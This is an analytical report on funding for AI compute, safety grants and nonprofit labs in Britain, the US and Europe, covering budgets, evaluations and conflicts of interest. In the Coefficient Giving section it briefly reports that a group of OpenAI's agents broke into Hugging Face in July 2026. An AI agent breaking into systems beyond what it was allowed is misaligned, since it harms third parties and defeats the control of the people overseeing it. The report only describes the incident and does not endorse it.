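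The $7 million a year pays for coordination rather than a large new machine. The centre will build a single national website where researchers can find and request resources. It will also train users, answer their questions, write documentation and work with the agencies and companies that supply the processors. At the pilot's pace of about 360 teams a year, this is about $19,000 a team. That could be good value if it brings people to machines they would not otherwise have found or known how to use, but it would be poor value if the companies lost interest and left little to coordinate.

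Even if the centre spent its whole budget renting processors at $3 an hour, it would get about 2.3 million GPU-hours a year, or 5% of what Isambard-AI can supply. America's new public capacity has to come from other budgets. The largest addition is Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas that NSF is funding separately. Bates wrote in 2024 that it would start operating during 2026 and offer 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, then NSF's largest system. When NSF announced the operations centre, it gave no sums and mentioned no wider increase in NAIRR spending for 2026.

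### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain bought the machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which began with Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller system at Cambridge with 1,024 Intel chips. This first stage is usually put at £250 million, although a June 2025 government notice, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, gives £300 million. According to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, investment in the two systems is expected to pass £350 million by 2030, and the government has promised a further £1 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by the same year. Both supercomputers are in use, but most of the expansion is still only planned.

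The government paid for an evaluation almost from the start. BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* records a contract with the consultancy London Economics for £265,224, about 0.1% of the programme's cost. The consultancy was hired to assess whether better access to computing had led to more scientific output, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. Its first report, published in November 2026, covers the programme's setup and early operation.

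Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that London Economics called the speed and efficiency of the Resource's set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Universities used the machines most, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The great majority of survey respondents said the benefits outweighed the time it took to get access, and about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

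The project count is solid evidence that researchers wanted the machines and got access to them. The two-fifths figure is weaker evidence, because it comes from people who had received free computer time and may hope for more, and because "innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a useful piece of code to a new drug. A survey of users also cannot show what they would have done without the programme. Some might have rented processors, used their university's cluster or run a smaller version of the same study.

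UKRI's lottery could supply the missing comparison. Middle-tier applicants who win the draw should on average resemble those who lose, so later differences would mostly reflect the computer time. If 40% of the winners and 30% of the losers produced something new, evaluators could credit the programme with only the difference of ten percentage points. One call would be too small to show this reliably, since 8 million GPU-hours is enough for at most 160 projects and perhaps as few as six. Evaluators would have to combine several calls and keep in touch with the losers, which would cost little compared with the machines.

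London Economics also found that the machines had enough capacity for everyone during the period it studied, but that this was starting to change. Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, now offers computer time to the start-ups it invests in, and the consultants saw early signs that capacity was limiting demand. The machines are also ageing, and a public supercomputer needs replacing every few years to keep its ranking. Salmon notes that in the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

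### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's public investments in AI computing produce an economic return of £6 for every £1 spent. The estimate covers those investments generally, so it does not measure what Isambard-AI and Dawn have already returned.

Salmon gives the ratio without the assumptions behind it. To calculate such a ratio, economists usually estimate how much extra research and business output the computing will lead to, put a money value on it, and reduce the value of benefits that arrive years later. They subtract what would have happened anyway and divide the rest by the public cost. Isambard-AI entered full service only in mid-2025, so most of the benefits in any such model have to be forecasts.

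The return on a programme depends heavily on how much of the benefit would have arrived without it. In an invented example, each £1 of spending is associated with £10 of benefits. If 40% of those benefits would have arrived anyway, the return is £6. At 70% it is £3, and at 90% it is £1, which only covers the spending. Asking users whether the computing helped them does not reveal that percentage.

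A high return would also not show whether the computing had produced public goods. A national economic model normally counts both a company's extra profit and the value of a dataset that anyone can download as benefits, so the £6 could come largely from ordinary commercial products. Supporting those products might be a sensible use of public money, but it would not help with the underpayment that makes mediation tools and safety research hard to fund.

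### An implausible forecast of demand

The third government report of November 2026 estimates how much computing Britain needs. The consultancy Technopolis puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-equivalent GPU-hours a year and predicts 1.1 trillion by 2031, about 30 times as much. These figures, as Salmon reports them, conflict with what else is known about British computing.

Even 33 billion GPU-hours a year would require about 3.8 million H100s running continuously, nearly as many as Epoch AI counts in all of America's frontier data centres. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts at full load, so the chips would need some 2.6 gigawatts, excluding cooling. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* puts Britain's total computing capacity at around 1.8 gigawatts. British companies also rent processors abroad, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

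Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, or about 5 billion of 33 billion GPU-hours. Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply at most 57 million GPU-hours a year, even counting each of Dawn's Intel chips as an H100. The estimate is almost 90 times that, and Britain's other public machines are far too small to make up the difference. Perhaps the 15% is a share of users rather than hours, or perhaps something went wrong when the consultants scaled up the survey answers. In either case, the figures are not a safe basis for deciding how large the next supercomputer should be.

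The survey behind the forecast was open to anyone. *Call for input*, published by the technology trade body techUK, invited responses from people who used, or expected to use, advanced computing for AI. Technopolis acknowledges that current users of national facilities are probably over-represented, but the survey's rougher findings are still useful. Almost half of users relied on local or private clusters, and national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. Few of UKRI's six priority areas would suit research in the arts and humanities, although a separate count of publications showed references to AI growing fastest in those fields, by more than 200% in five years, presumably from a low base.

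### Europe and the American states

The European Union has put more emphasis on companies. By October 2025 EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, had selected 19 "AI Factories". Each combines access to a supercomputer with staff who help users prepare data, adapt models and learn to run them. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time to develop products. Requests for up to 50,000 GPU-hours can take a fast route, while larger ones go through a fuller review. The Commission has also announced a plan to raise €20 billion in public and private investment for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

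New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes, launched in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private commitments. Its first machine, in Buffalo, began operating that autumn. Researchers get access through the member institutions, which makes Empire AI closer to a club good than the national programmes are. Membership settles some of the arguments over who deserves computing time, because each institution has helped to pay, but it doesn't help a tenants' group or a small charity outside the consortium.

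California has so far moved more slowly than New York, which had universities ready to share the cost of Empire AI. A 2025 California law, SB 53, provided for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027, but the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Safety, checking and civic tools

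None of these programmes publishes the share of its computer time that goes to AI safety, checking scientific results or civic tools such as mediation software. The programmes' stated aims and the wording of their calls give only an indirect indication.

The American pilot emphasised safety at first. Its opening call in 2024 asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing and interpretability. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the social effects of AI. Bates mentions projects on deepfake detection and AI safety, and one in which doctoral students at the University of Utah tested whether compressed language models, which cost less to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. Bruch lists interpretability, security and trust among NAIRR's current goals. Even a complete list of project titles would reveal little about safety's share of the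 computing time, because a safety project might use a few hundred hours and a materials project a few hundred thousand.

In Britain, safer AI is among the aims London Economics had to evaluate, but it is not one of the six priority areas in UKRI's 2026 call. The four areas in the June 2025 call were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. A team building a checker of scientific claims could reasonably apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and AI-assisted ways of working, but no heading suits a team building a mediation tool. Safety researchers have other routes. In 2023 the government promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the AIRR, and the Alignment Project offers cloud computing alongside its grants.

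Agencies could publish more data on how they allocate computing time. UKRI already knows each project's subject and GPU-hours, so a yearly table of hours by subject would take little work. Some projects would be hard to classify, such as a study of what happens inside a model that designs proteins, but even a rough table would show whether safety received 1% of the hours or 20%.

The rules also suit some public goods better than others. A fixed allocation works well for training a checker or running a set of tests, because the results remain available after the work ends. A mediation tool needs inference for as long as people use it. UKRI's projects last a year at most, and a town could not rely on a service that the government might pause during a negotiation. Public compute can help build such a tool, but somebody else has to provide the compute to keep it running.

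### Start-ups, staff and data

Critics object that free computing subsidises private companies, and Britain's programme does so openly. UKRI has offered small and medium-sized firms up to 20,000 GPU-hours, worth about $60,000 at $3 an hour, to develop AI products before launch. A start-up can use the time to build a product and then keep it behind a login. None of the four criteria in the 2026 call rewards an applicant for releasing a model, its code or its data.

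The government can answer that companies must put in their own money. When a small company is developing a product, British subsidy rules limit computer time to 45% of its eligible project costs. A company with $450,000 of computing would therefore need a project worth at least $1 million and would have to find the other $550,000 itself. For an earlier-stage feasibility study, the limit is 70%, and the company's own share falls to about $193,000. These rules make a firm less likely to waste its allocation, but they don't show that the firm needed it, since a company able to find $550,000 might have rented the processors anyway.

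The cost of the subsidy depends on how busy the supercomputer is. Another hour costs little more than the electricity when the machine is half empty, so there is no good reason to turn a start-up away, but once it is full, the start-up takes time from another project. London Economics found spare capacity in the programme's early months and growing pressure more recently, so the objection to the subsidy is getting stronger. The programme could charge companies once the machine fills up, or give priority to those that agree to release what they build. Some start-ups would then stay away, but this would matter less when others were waiting.

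Another criticism is that researchers are often held back by something other than a lack of processors. *Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found them more worried about finding skilled people and good data than about computing. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. The main exceptions were people who already used a lot of computing and wanted more. The paper came out in 2024, and large-scale experiments have become much more expensive since, so computing may now be a greater concern. The result still suggests a weakness in UKRI's call, which favours applicants who have used such machines before, as they may be the ones most likely to say that computing holds them back.

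Projects also need staff to use their computer time. If a project with 150,000 GPU-hours needs two research engineers for a year at $150,000 each, it must find $300,000 in salaries that UKRI's call does not provide. Grants from elsewhere may cover the salaries, but a laboratory that loses its grant may keep its allocation and have no staff left to use it. Government Executive reports that NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, one of the subjects the NAIRR pilot had supported with computer time.

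The American operations centre will offer training and help in finding data, and Europe's AI Factories employ specialists for the same purpose. This support should most help people who have never used a supercomputer, including many of those building civic tools. It does not pay for a mediator to label transcripts of old disputes, or for a year of an engineer's time. A small team needs a grant for those, and usually has to apply for it separately from the computer time, with no guarantee that both will arrive in the same year.

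## Grants for safety research

A grant can pay for what a computing allocation doesn't cover, such as two years of a researcher's salary. Most safety research outside the AI companies depends on grants. Governments provide some of the money, and foundations and rich individuals provide more of it. The private funders expect to give far more in 2026 than in 2025, but they employ few people who can judge a proposal. A growing part of their money comes from shares in the companies whose models the researchers study.

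### From proposal to renewal

A grant begins with a call or a referral. In a call, the funder publishes a topic and a deadline, and anyone eligible can apply. In a referral, someone the funder trusts recommends a researcher, or its staff notice a gap and look for someone to fill it. Referrals are quicker, but they tend to miss people outside the funder's circle. Critics of AI safety funding complain that too much of it is awarded through social networks in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

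The grantmaker then reads the proposal, interviews the applicant, asks outside experts whether the idea could work and reviews the budget. A careful grantmaker also tries to estimate additionality, meaning whether the applicant would do the work anyway with someone else's money. A committee or donor approves the award, and the money usually arrives in instalments. Near the end of the grant, the funder decides whether to renew it. That decision can matter more than the first one, because a nonprofit with six months of money left will start to lose staff.

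The amount a funder can give away depends on its grantmakers' time and the size of each grant. If investigating a grant takes 60 hours, a grantmaker who works 1,600 hours a year can make about 26 grants. At $500,000 per grant, that comes to $13 million, so a funder would need 77 grantmakers to give away $1 billion a year. At $5 million per grant, it would need eight. A funder short of staff therefore has a strong reason to make large grants to organisations it already knows, whether or not those are the best use of the money.

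Hiring more grantmakers would help only if they could tell, for example, a promising way of detecting deception in a model from one that merely sounds promising. Most people who can do that could also do the research themselves or earn much more at an AI company.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's main public fund for this work is the Alignment Project, which the government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund supports research in fields from computer science to economics. It can add cloud computing to a grant, so a team does not have to win separate competitions for money and computing in the same year.

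The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of grants. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before submitting full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

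The two stages saved applicants a lot of work. If a first application takes three days and a full proposal another 15, the round took about 3,900 days of applicants' time. If all 800 applicants had written full proposals, it would have taken at least 12,000. Even with two stages, more than nine in ten applicants did the work and received no funding.

New partners had raised the total to £27 million by the time the institute announced the winners in early 2026. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also help pay for this government programme, which studies the safety of their own products. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total.

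Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects. The extra money probably let significantly more go ahead, though some of the additional projects might have found another funder.

The institute chose three projects to show the range of its grants. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including the question of when a system should deliberately forget what it has learned about a user. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the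 procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Existing optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. The Stanford method should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might make it easier to steer training towards safer ones.

The awards are less than a year old, and the institute's descriptions of these projects cover plans rather than findings. Applications for a second round were due to open in the summer of 2026, according to the announcement of the winners. But the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and directs researchers to other academic grants that the institute expects to offer. An economist who moved into alignment research for this fund may have to leave the field when the grant ends.

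### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for high-risk research, backs the Alignment Project and runs a larger programme of its own, Safeguarded AI. Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million and began under the mathematician David Dalrymple. ARIA gives its programme directors wide discretion instead of relying mainly on panels.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that control things like electricity grids. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as a blackout in a hospital. An AI system that proposed an action would have to prove that the action was safe according to the model, and a simple program would check the proof. The main objection to this approach is that the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the grid.

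ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part of the work. It later dropped that award because commercial models were improving quickly, and put more emphasis on general tools for writing and checking mathematical specifications. The programme's early output was mostly theory and prototype software. Cancelling the award was hard on teams that had prepared bids, but it was probably better than funding a system that companies were about to overtake. A fund that has already committed all its money to 60 projects can't redirect it as easily.

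### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over $200 million of it from other donors. That total covers about a dozen causes, including AI safety, global health and farmed animal welfare.

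*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, gives the most useful comparison of funders, though many of its figures are estimates. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors, comes from doubling the figure for the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice, when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
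|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |

With several smaller funders added, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is a rough count of money awarded, and the 2026 figure is a forecast.

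Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications. The bulletin counts 226 published grants in 2025, an average of about $1.8 million each, but the sizes vary widely. Open Philanthropy's earlier list includes $59,400 for a laboratory group in Berkeley, $140,382 for training camps and about $1.6 million for the running costs of Timaeus, a research nonprofit. A more typical academic grant gave two Canadian professors $412,500 over two years to make AI agents more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

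Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their users, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. At $1.35 to the pound, that is about as much as the Alignment Project gave to all 60 of its projects combined.

The grant soon looked well timed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that expertise like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

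Berger is judging his own organisation's grant, but he is probably right about the early years, when few companies would have paid for such work. The next $36 million is less certain to fund work that would otherwise go unfunded, because OpenAI has now shown that it wants this expertise and could easily afford it. But if OpenAI paid most of Redwood's budget, outsiders would have less reason to trust Redwood's account of what OpenAI's agents did, so the grant's main benefit from now on may be to keep Redwood independent.

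### The $40 billion projection

Berger also cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away about $37 billion, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion" and compared to four or five Gates Foundations.

The projection depends on both companies going public near their expected valuations, on the donors keeping their promises, and on an annual payout rate of 10%. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their investment assets a year. At that rate, the total would fall by half to $18.5 billion. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund and get an immediate tax deduction, with no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

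The $40 billion is also for every cause, not just AI safety. AI safety might get a small share, but that would be enough to transform the field. Five percent of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders in the bulletin together expect to give in 2026.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, and a nonprofit still controls the company. In the company's October 2025 reorganisation, this nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received a stake that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. On paper, that made it richer than the Gates Foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives a value of $167 billion for the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

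| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares and rights to shares, end of 2025 | $167 billion | Estimated value, not cash |
| Grants in 2025 | About $41 million | Awarded to more than 200 organisations |
| Pledge for curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Promised, with no end date |
| All programmes, year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Forecast |
| First life-sciences grants, April 2026 | $100 million | Announced |
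| AI resilience grants, June 2026 | More than $130 million | Close to final |
| Health datasets, September 2026 | More than $125 million | Announced |
| Community nonprofits, October 2026 | $50 million | Awarded to 163 organisations |

Nearly all the money the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025 came from one programme. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) lists job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy among the programme's purposes. The foundation gave nothing to AI safety that year, according to the bulletin. Its grants equalled about 0.025% of its assets. It would have given more than $8 billion at the 5% payout rate for private foundations, but it has filed its taxes as a public charity, which the rule does not cover.

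The foundation's slow start is understandable. It held the new stake for only two months of 2025, and the stake was in a private company, whose shares are harder to sell than listed ones. The foundation also had almost no staff, and OpenAI's tax return for its nonprofit lists only one employee in 2024.

Spending picked up in 2026. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* forecasts spending of at least $1 billion, which is meant to include early payments towards the $25 billion pledge described in the same update. The four sets of grants in the table total a little over $400 million. Even at $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to fulfil the pledge, so it will have to spend much faster if it means to use the money while today's safety problems are still current.

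It is unclear how much of this will reach safety research. "AI resilience" covers defences against engineered diseases, defences against cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives no breakdown of the $130 million. If the foundation split it evenly among these four areas, model safety would get about $33 million, slightly less than Redwood's grant from Coefficient.

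Some of the other money does pay for public goods. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes grants for open datasets on how the body absorbs drugs and for publishing the records of failed drug programmes. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are less tied to the donor's products than AI companies' gifts of computing credits. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) says recipients may use any company's tools, or none.

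### Too few grantmakers

People who write about the shortage of grantmakers often cite Coefficient's technical safety team, where three investigators are said to have evaluated more than $140 million of grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. The bulletin's figures suggest a much milder shortage, with 70 staff and $400 million, or about $6 million each. Both counts may be accurate. The smaller one covers the investigators on one team, while the larger one is more recent and includes people who work on policy or in other roles. The $47 million figure describes the worst bottleneck and shouldn't be applied to the whole field.

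Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. Distributing an extra $1.85 billion a year would take about 40 more investigators even if each handled $47 million, a pace that already leaves little time for unfamiliar applicants. The shortage is most extreme at the OpenAI Foundation. The bulletin forecasts that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 with a staff of two, although it has been hiring.

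Good projects may be scarcer than people to judge them. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate between Berger and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, discussed whether there are enough talented people to absorb the new money. The Alignment Project's first call offers a little evidence. Staff judged 101 of more than 800 applications worth developing, and reviewers backed 60 of those. That is a respectable number for a new programme, but it used only £27 million. A call for £500 million would need about 1,100 projects of the same average size, more than the total number of applications.

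Funders have several ways to manage with few staff. The Alignment Project brought in outside experts to review full proposals. Manifund, an online platform, gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who can each make awards on their own judgement, sometimes within days. According to the bulletin, Manifund had one member of staff and made 234 grants in 2025, more than Coefficient published. Those grants averaged about $26,000, so a bad one lost little money, but funders would not want to hand out $36 million this way.

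The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a more elaborate method. Several recommenders study the same applicants, and each estimates how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. Software uses these estimates to calculate how each recommender would divide a budget, and the donor decides how much weight to give each recommender. An applicant whom one recommender strongly favors can therefore succeed even if the others are indifferent, whereas a committee might have compromised on a safer choice. The fund made 89 grants in 2025. The process is slow. Applications for 2026 closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, is trying to run a lighter version four times a year.

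None of these methods removes the need for judgement, and nor would pull funding, since somebody has to define the result.

### Money tied to AI companies' shares

Most of the new donors' wealth is in AI company shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. That creates a financial risk, because the money could disappear, and a conflict of interest, because the donors profit when the companies do well.

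In 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, set up the Future Fund, which committed well over $100 million within months, some of it to AI safety. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money they had been promised. Some who had been paid worried that the bankruptcy estate might demand the money back.

A fall in AI share prices would be less sudden than a fraud, and the OpenAI Foundation could survive a very large fall. If its assets lost 80% of their value, it would still have about $33 billion, enough to spend $1 billion a year for 33 years, provided it could sell the shares. Nonprofits that hire staff in the expectation of money from a donor's unsold shares are in more danger.

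There is also an argument for leaving the money in AI shares. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran, in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), showed that a foundation fighting a harm may do better by investing in the companies that cause it, since the investment pays most when the harm is greatest. If AI advances faster than expected, AI shares will probably rise and safety researchers will have more money when they need it. But the hedge would fail if a serious accident cut the companies' value, which could shrink the safety budget when demand for investigators was highest.

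The conflict of interest is harder to measure because a donor can influence a field without suppressing anything. If it prefers research on making models more reliable to research on whether governments should restrict them, applicants will soon learn which proposals succeed. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case. Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and runs the foundation's resilience programme, wants the foundation to support independent institutions that evaluate models. OpenAI's models would be among the first they examined, and a damning report could reduce the value of the foundation's assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that more than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed out of concern over whether assets meant for the public would serve it.

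Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, according to the foundation's announcement. This may help, since he is well able to tell good safety research from bad. But one knowledgeable board member is limited protection against a conflict of interest that involves most of the foundation's wealth.

Coefficient is further removed from the companies, but it still has ties to Anthropic. Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and does not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic's executives favour it as a channel for their giving, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Berger also argues that somebody has to build this expertise before governments are ready to regulate, that nobody should want companies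 to regulate themselves, and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. This is a good argument for accepting the money now, but a weaker one for depending on it permanently.

Having several funders protects an organization less when their money comes from the same industry. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The money behind those three came mainly from Facebook, Google and Skype, respectively. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has also invested in Anthropic. FAR.AI would survive the loss of one funder, but a crash in technology shares could hurt most of its backers at once.

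Donors could reduce both problems by selling some of their shares and endowing research groups with a mixture of other assets. A laboratory would need a $100 million endowment to spend $5 million a year at a 5% payout. It could then publish whatever it found without worrying about whether its grant would be renewed. The donor would lose the power to stop paying if the laboratory became complacent, and the OpenAI Foundation would also have to give up part of its stake in the company it controls. Public funding does not depend on share prices, but it can also stop, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows.

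### Judging the results

Grants, grantees and dollars are easy to count, but they measure what funders put in. Papers, software, tests and trained researchers are better measures of output, and a funder could list them for each grant. However, a count of papers does not distinguish important methods from forgettable ones.

Some kinds of research are easier to judge than others. An experiment can show whether the Stanford optimiser reaches solutions with the predicted probabilities in a large model, and other laboratories can repeat it. The economists' work on incentives may lead to elegant theorems, but it may not be clear for ten years whether anyone has used them to design a safer system. A funder that cared too much about measurable results would always choose the optimiser over the work on incentives.

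OpenAI's decision to bring in Redwood after the Hugging Face breach is good evidence that Redwood does good work, since OpenAI had a serious problem and could have asked almost anyone. But Redwood is only one grantee, and citing it makes Coefficient look good. A fair assessment would also have to include the grants that failed, which funders have little reason to publicize.

Research on other grants suggests that safety grants may produce less additional research than funders hope. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won grants from America's National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The effect was small most likely because many of the scientists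 who missed out found money elsewhere and did similar work. Safety researchers have fewer other sources of funding than medical scientists, so a safety grant may well have a larger effect.

The AI Security Institute could estimate the effect of the Alignment Project's grants by comparing the lowest-scoring winners with the highest-scoring of the 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded. With so few applicants the estimate would be rough, but the comparison would at least show how many of the unfunded applicants carried out their projects anyway.

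## Nonprofit laboratories

Funders can also pay for an organisation instead of a project. A two-year grant ends whether or not the software works, and the engineers who wrote it then look for other jobs. A nonprofit laboratory with its own staff and machines can keep a team together through several versions of a system and maintain the old ones. A laboratory costs far more than a grant. As AI research has become more expensive, some of the best-known laboratories have lost their leaders to companies or set up companies of their own.

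### What a standing laboratory adds

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released its first OLMo language model in February 2024 and the third generation in November 2025. The team could reuse its data-cleaning software, training code and tests for each new model. If a funder had instead given ten universities two-year grants to train one model each, every group would have had to build much of this itself, and many of the students who built it would have graduated before work on a second model began.

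A laboratory can also plan around machines it will have for years, whereas UKRI's allocations last a year at most. NSF supports Ai2 through a programme meant to fill the gap between individual research grants and large national facilities.

Old releases also need maintenance. By August 2026 Ai2 had put more than 900 models and 1,200 datasets on Hugging Face, which agreed to roughly triple the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes. In the announcement of that deal (Ai2, 2026), Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, says that keeping the material available takes dedicated storage and bandwidth. A professor whose grant has ended rarely has dedicated storage, bandwidth, or anyone to fix a dataset that no longer loads.

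However, a laboratory has to pay its staff even in years when it has no good ideas. Ending a laboratory's funding is also harder for a donor than declining to renew a project grant, because it may put 200 people out of work.

### Endowments, fixed terms and spin-outs

The traditional nonprofit laboratory is an institute that a rich donor supports indefinitely. An endowment is the safest version, but it takes a lot of capital. Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. At a 5% payout, an endowment would need $2.9 billion to cover that. Donors more often give year by year, which leaves an institute nearly as dependent on renewal as any other grantee.

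A focused research organisation (FRO) is a nonprofit team with funding for a fixed term, often about five years, to build one shared tool or dataset. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the form in 2020 for projects that need too much engineering for a university laboratory and would earn too little for a start-up. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that Marblestone co-founded, has since launched several. One of them, E11 Bio, is trying to reduce the cost of mapping the connections in a brain. Another develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check.

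An FRO has a specification and an end date, so it is less likely to stray from its purpose. But its staff have good reason to start looking for new jobs in the fourth year, and someone else has to maintain what they built after the FRO closes. FROs are better suited to building a dataset, which a team can finish, than a mediation tool that needs a new underlying model every year or two.

Some nonprofits own a company or spin one out. Customers and investors then cover costs that donors won't, but may want something other than what the public needs. Spin-outs also don't reliably support the parent. GeekWire reports that Apple bought Xnor.ai, which began at Ai2, for an estimated $200 million in 2020. Contributions still made up at least 99% of Ai2's revenue in each of the next four years.

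### Ai2 and OLMo

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. Its expenses rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024. It ended 2024 with net assets of $81 million, enough to cover less than seven months of spending at that year's rate, so it depends heavily on its donors.

Ai2's main donor is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, which also supports bioscience and environmental work. A 5% annual payout from the fund would be $155 million, and Ai2's 2024 expenses equal 94% of that. Ai2 has other donors, but the fund could hardly have supported the institute's continued growth without neglecting its other causes.

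The institute's best-known product is OLMo (now written Olmo), a family of open-source language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of the "model flow", which includes the finished models, the training data, the code, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). An open-weight release includes only the finished model. With Olmo 3, a researcher who finds a false claim in the model's output can also search the training data for the source and compare checkpoints to see when the model picked it up.

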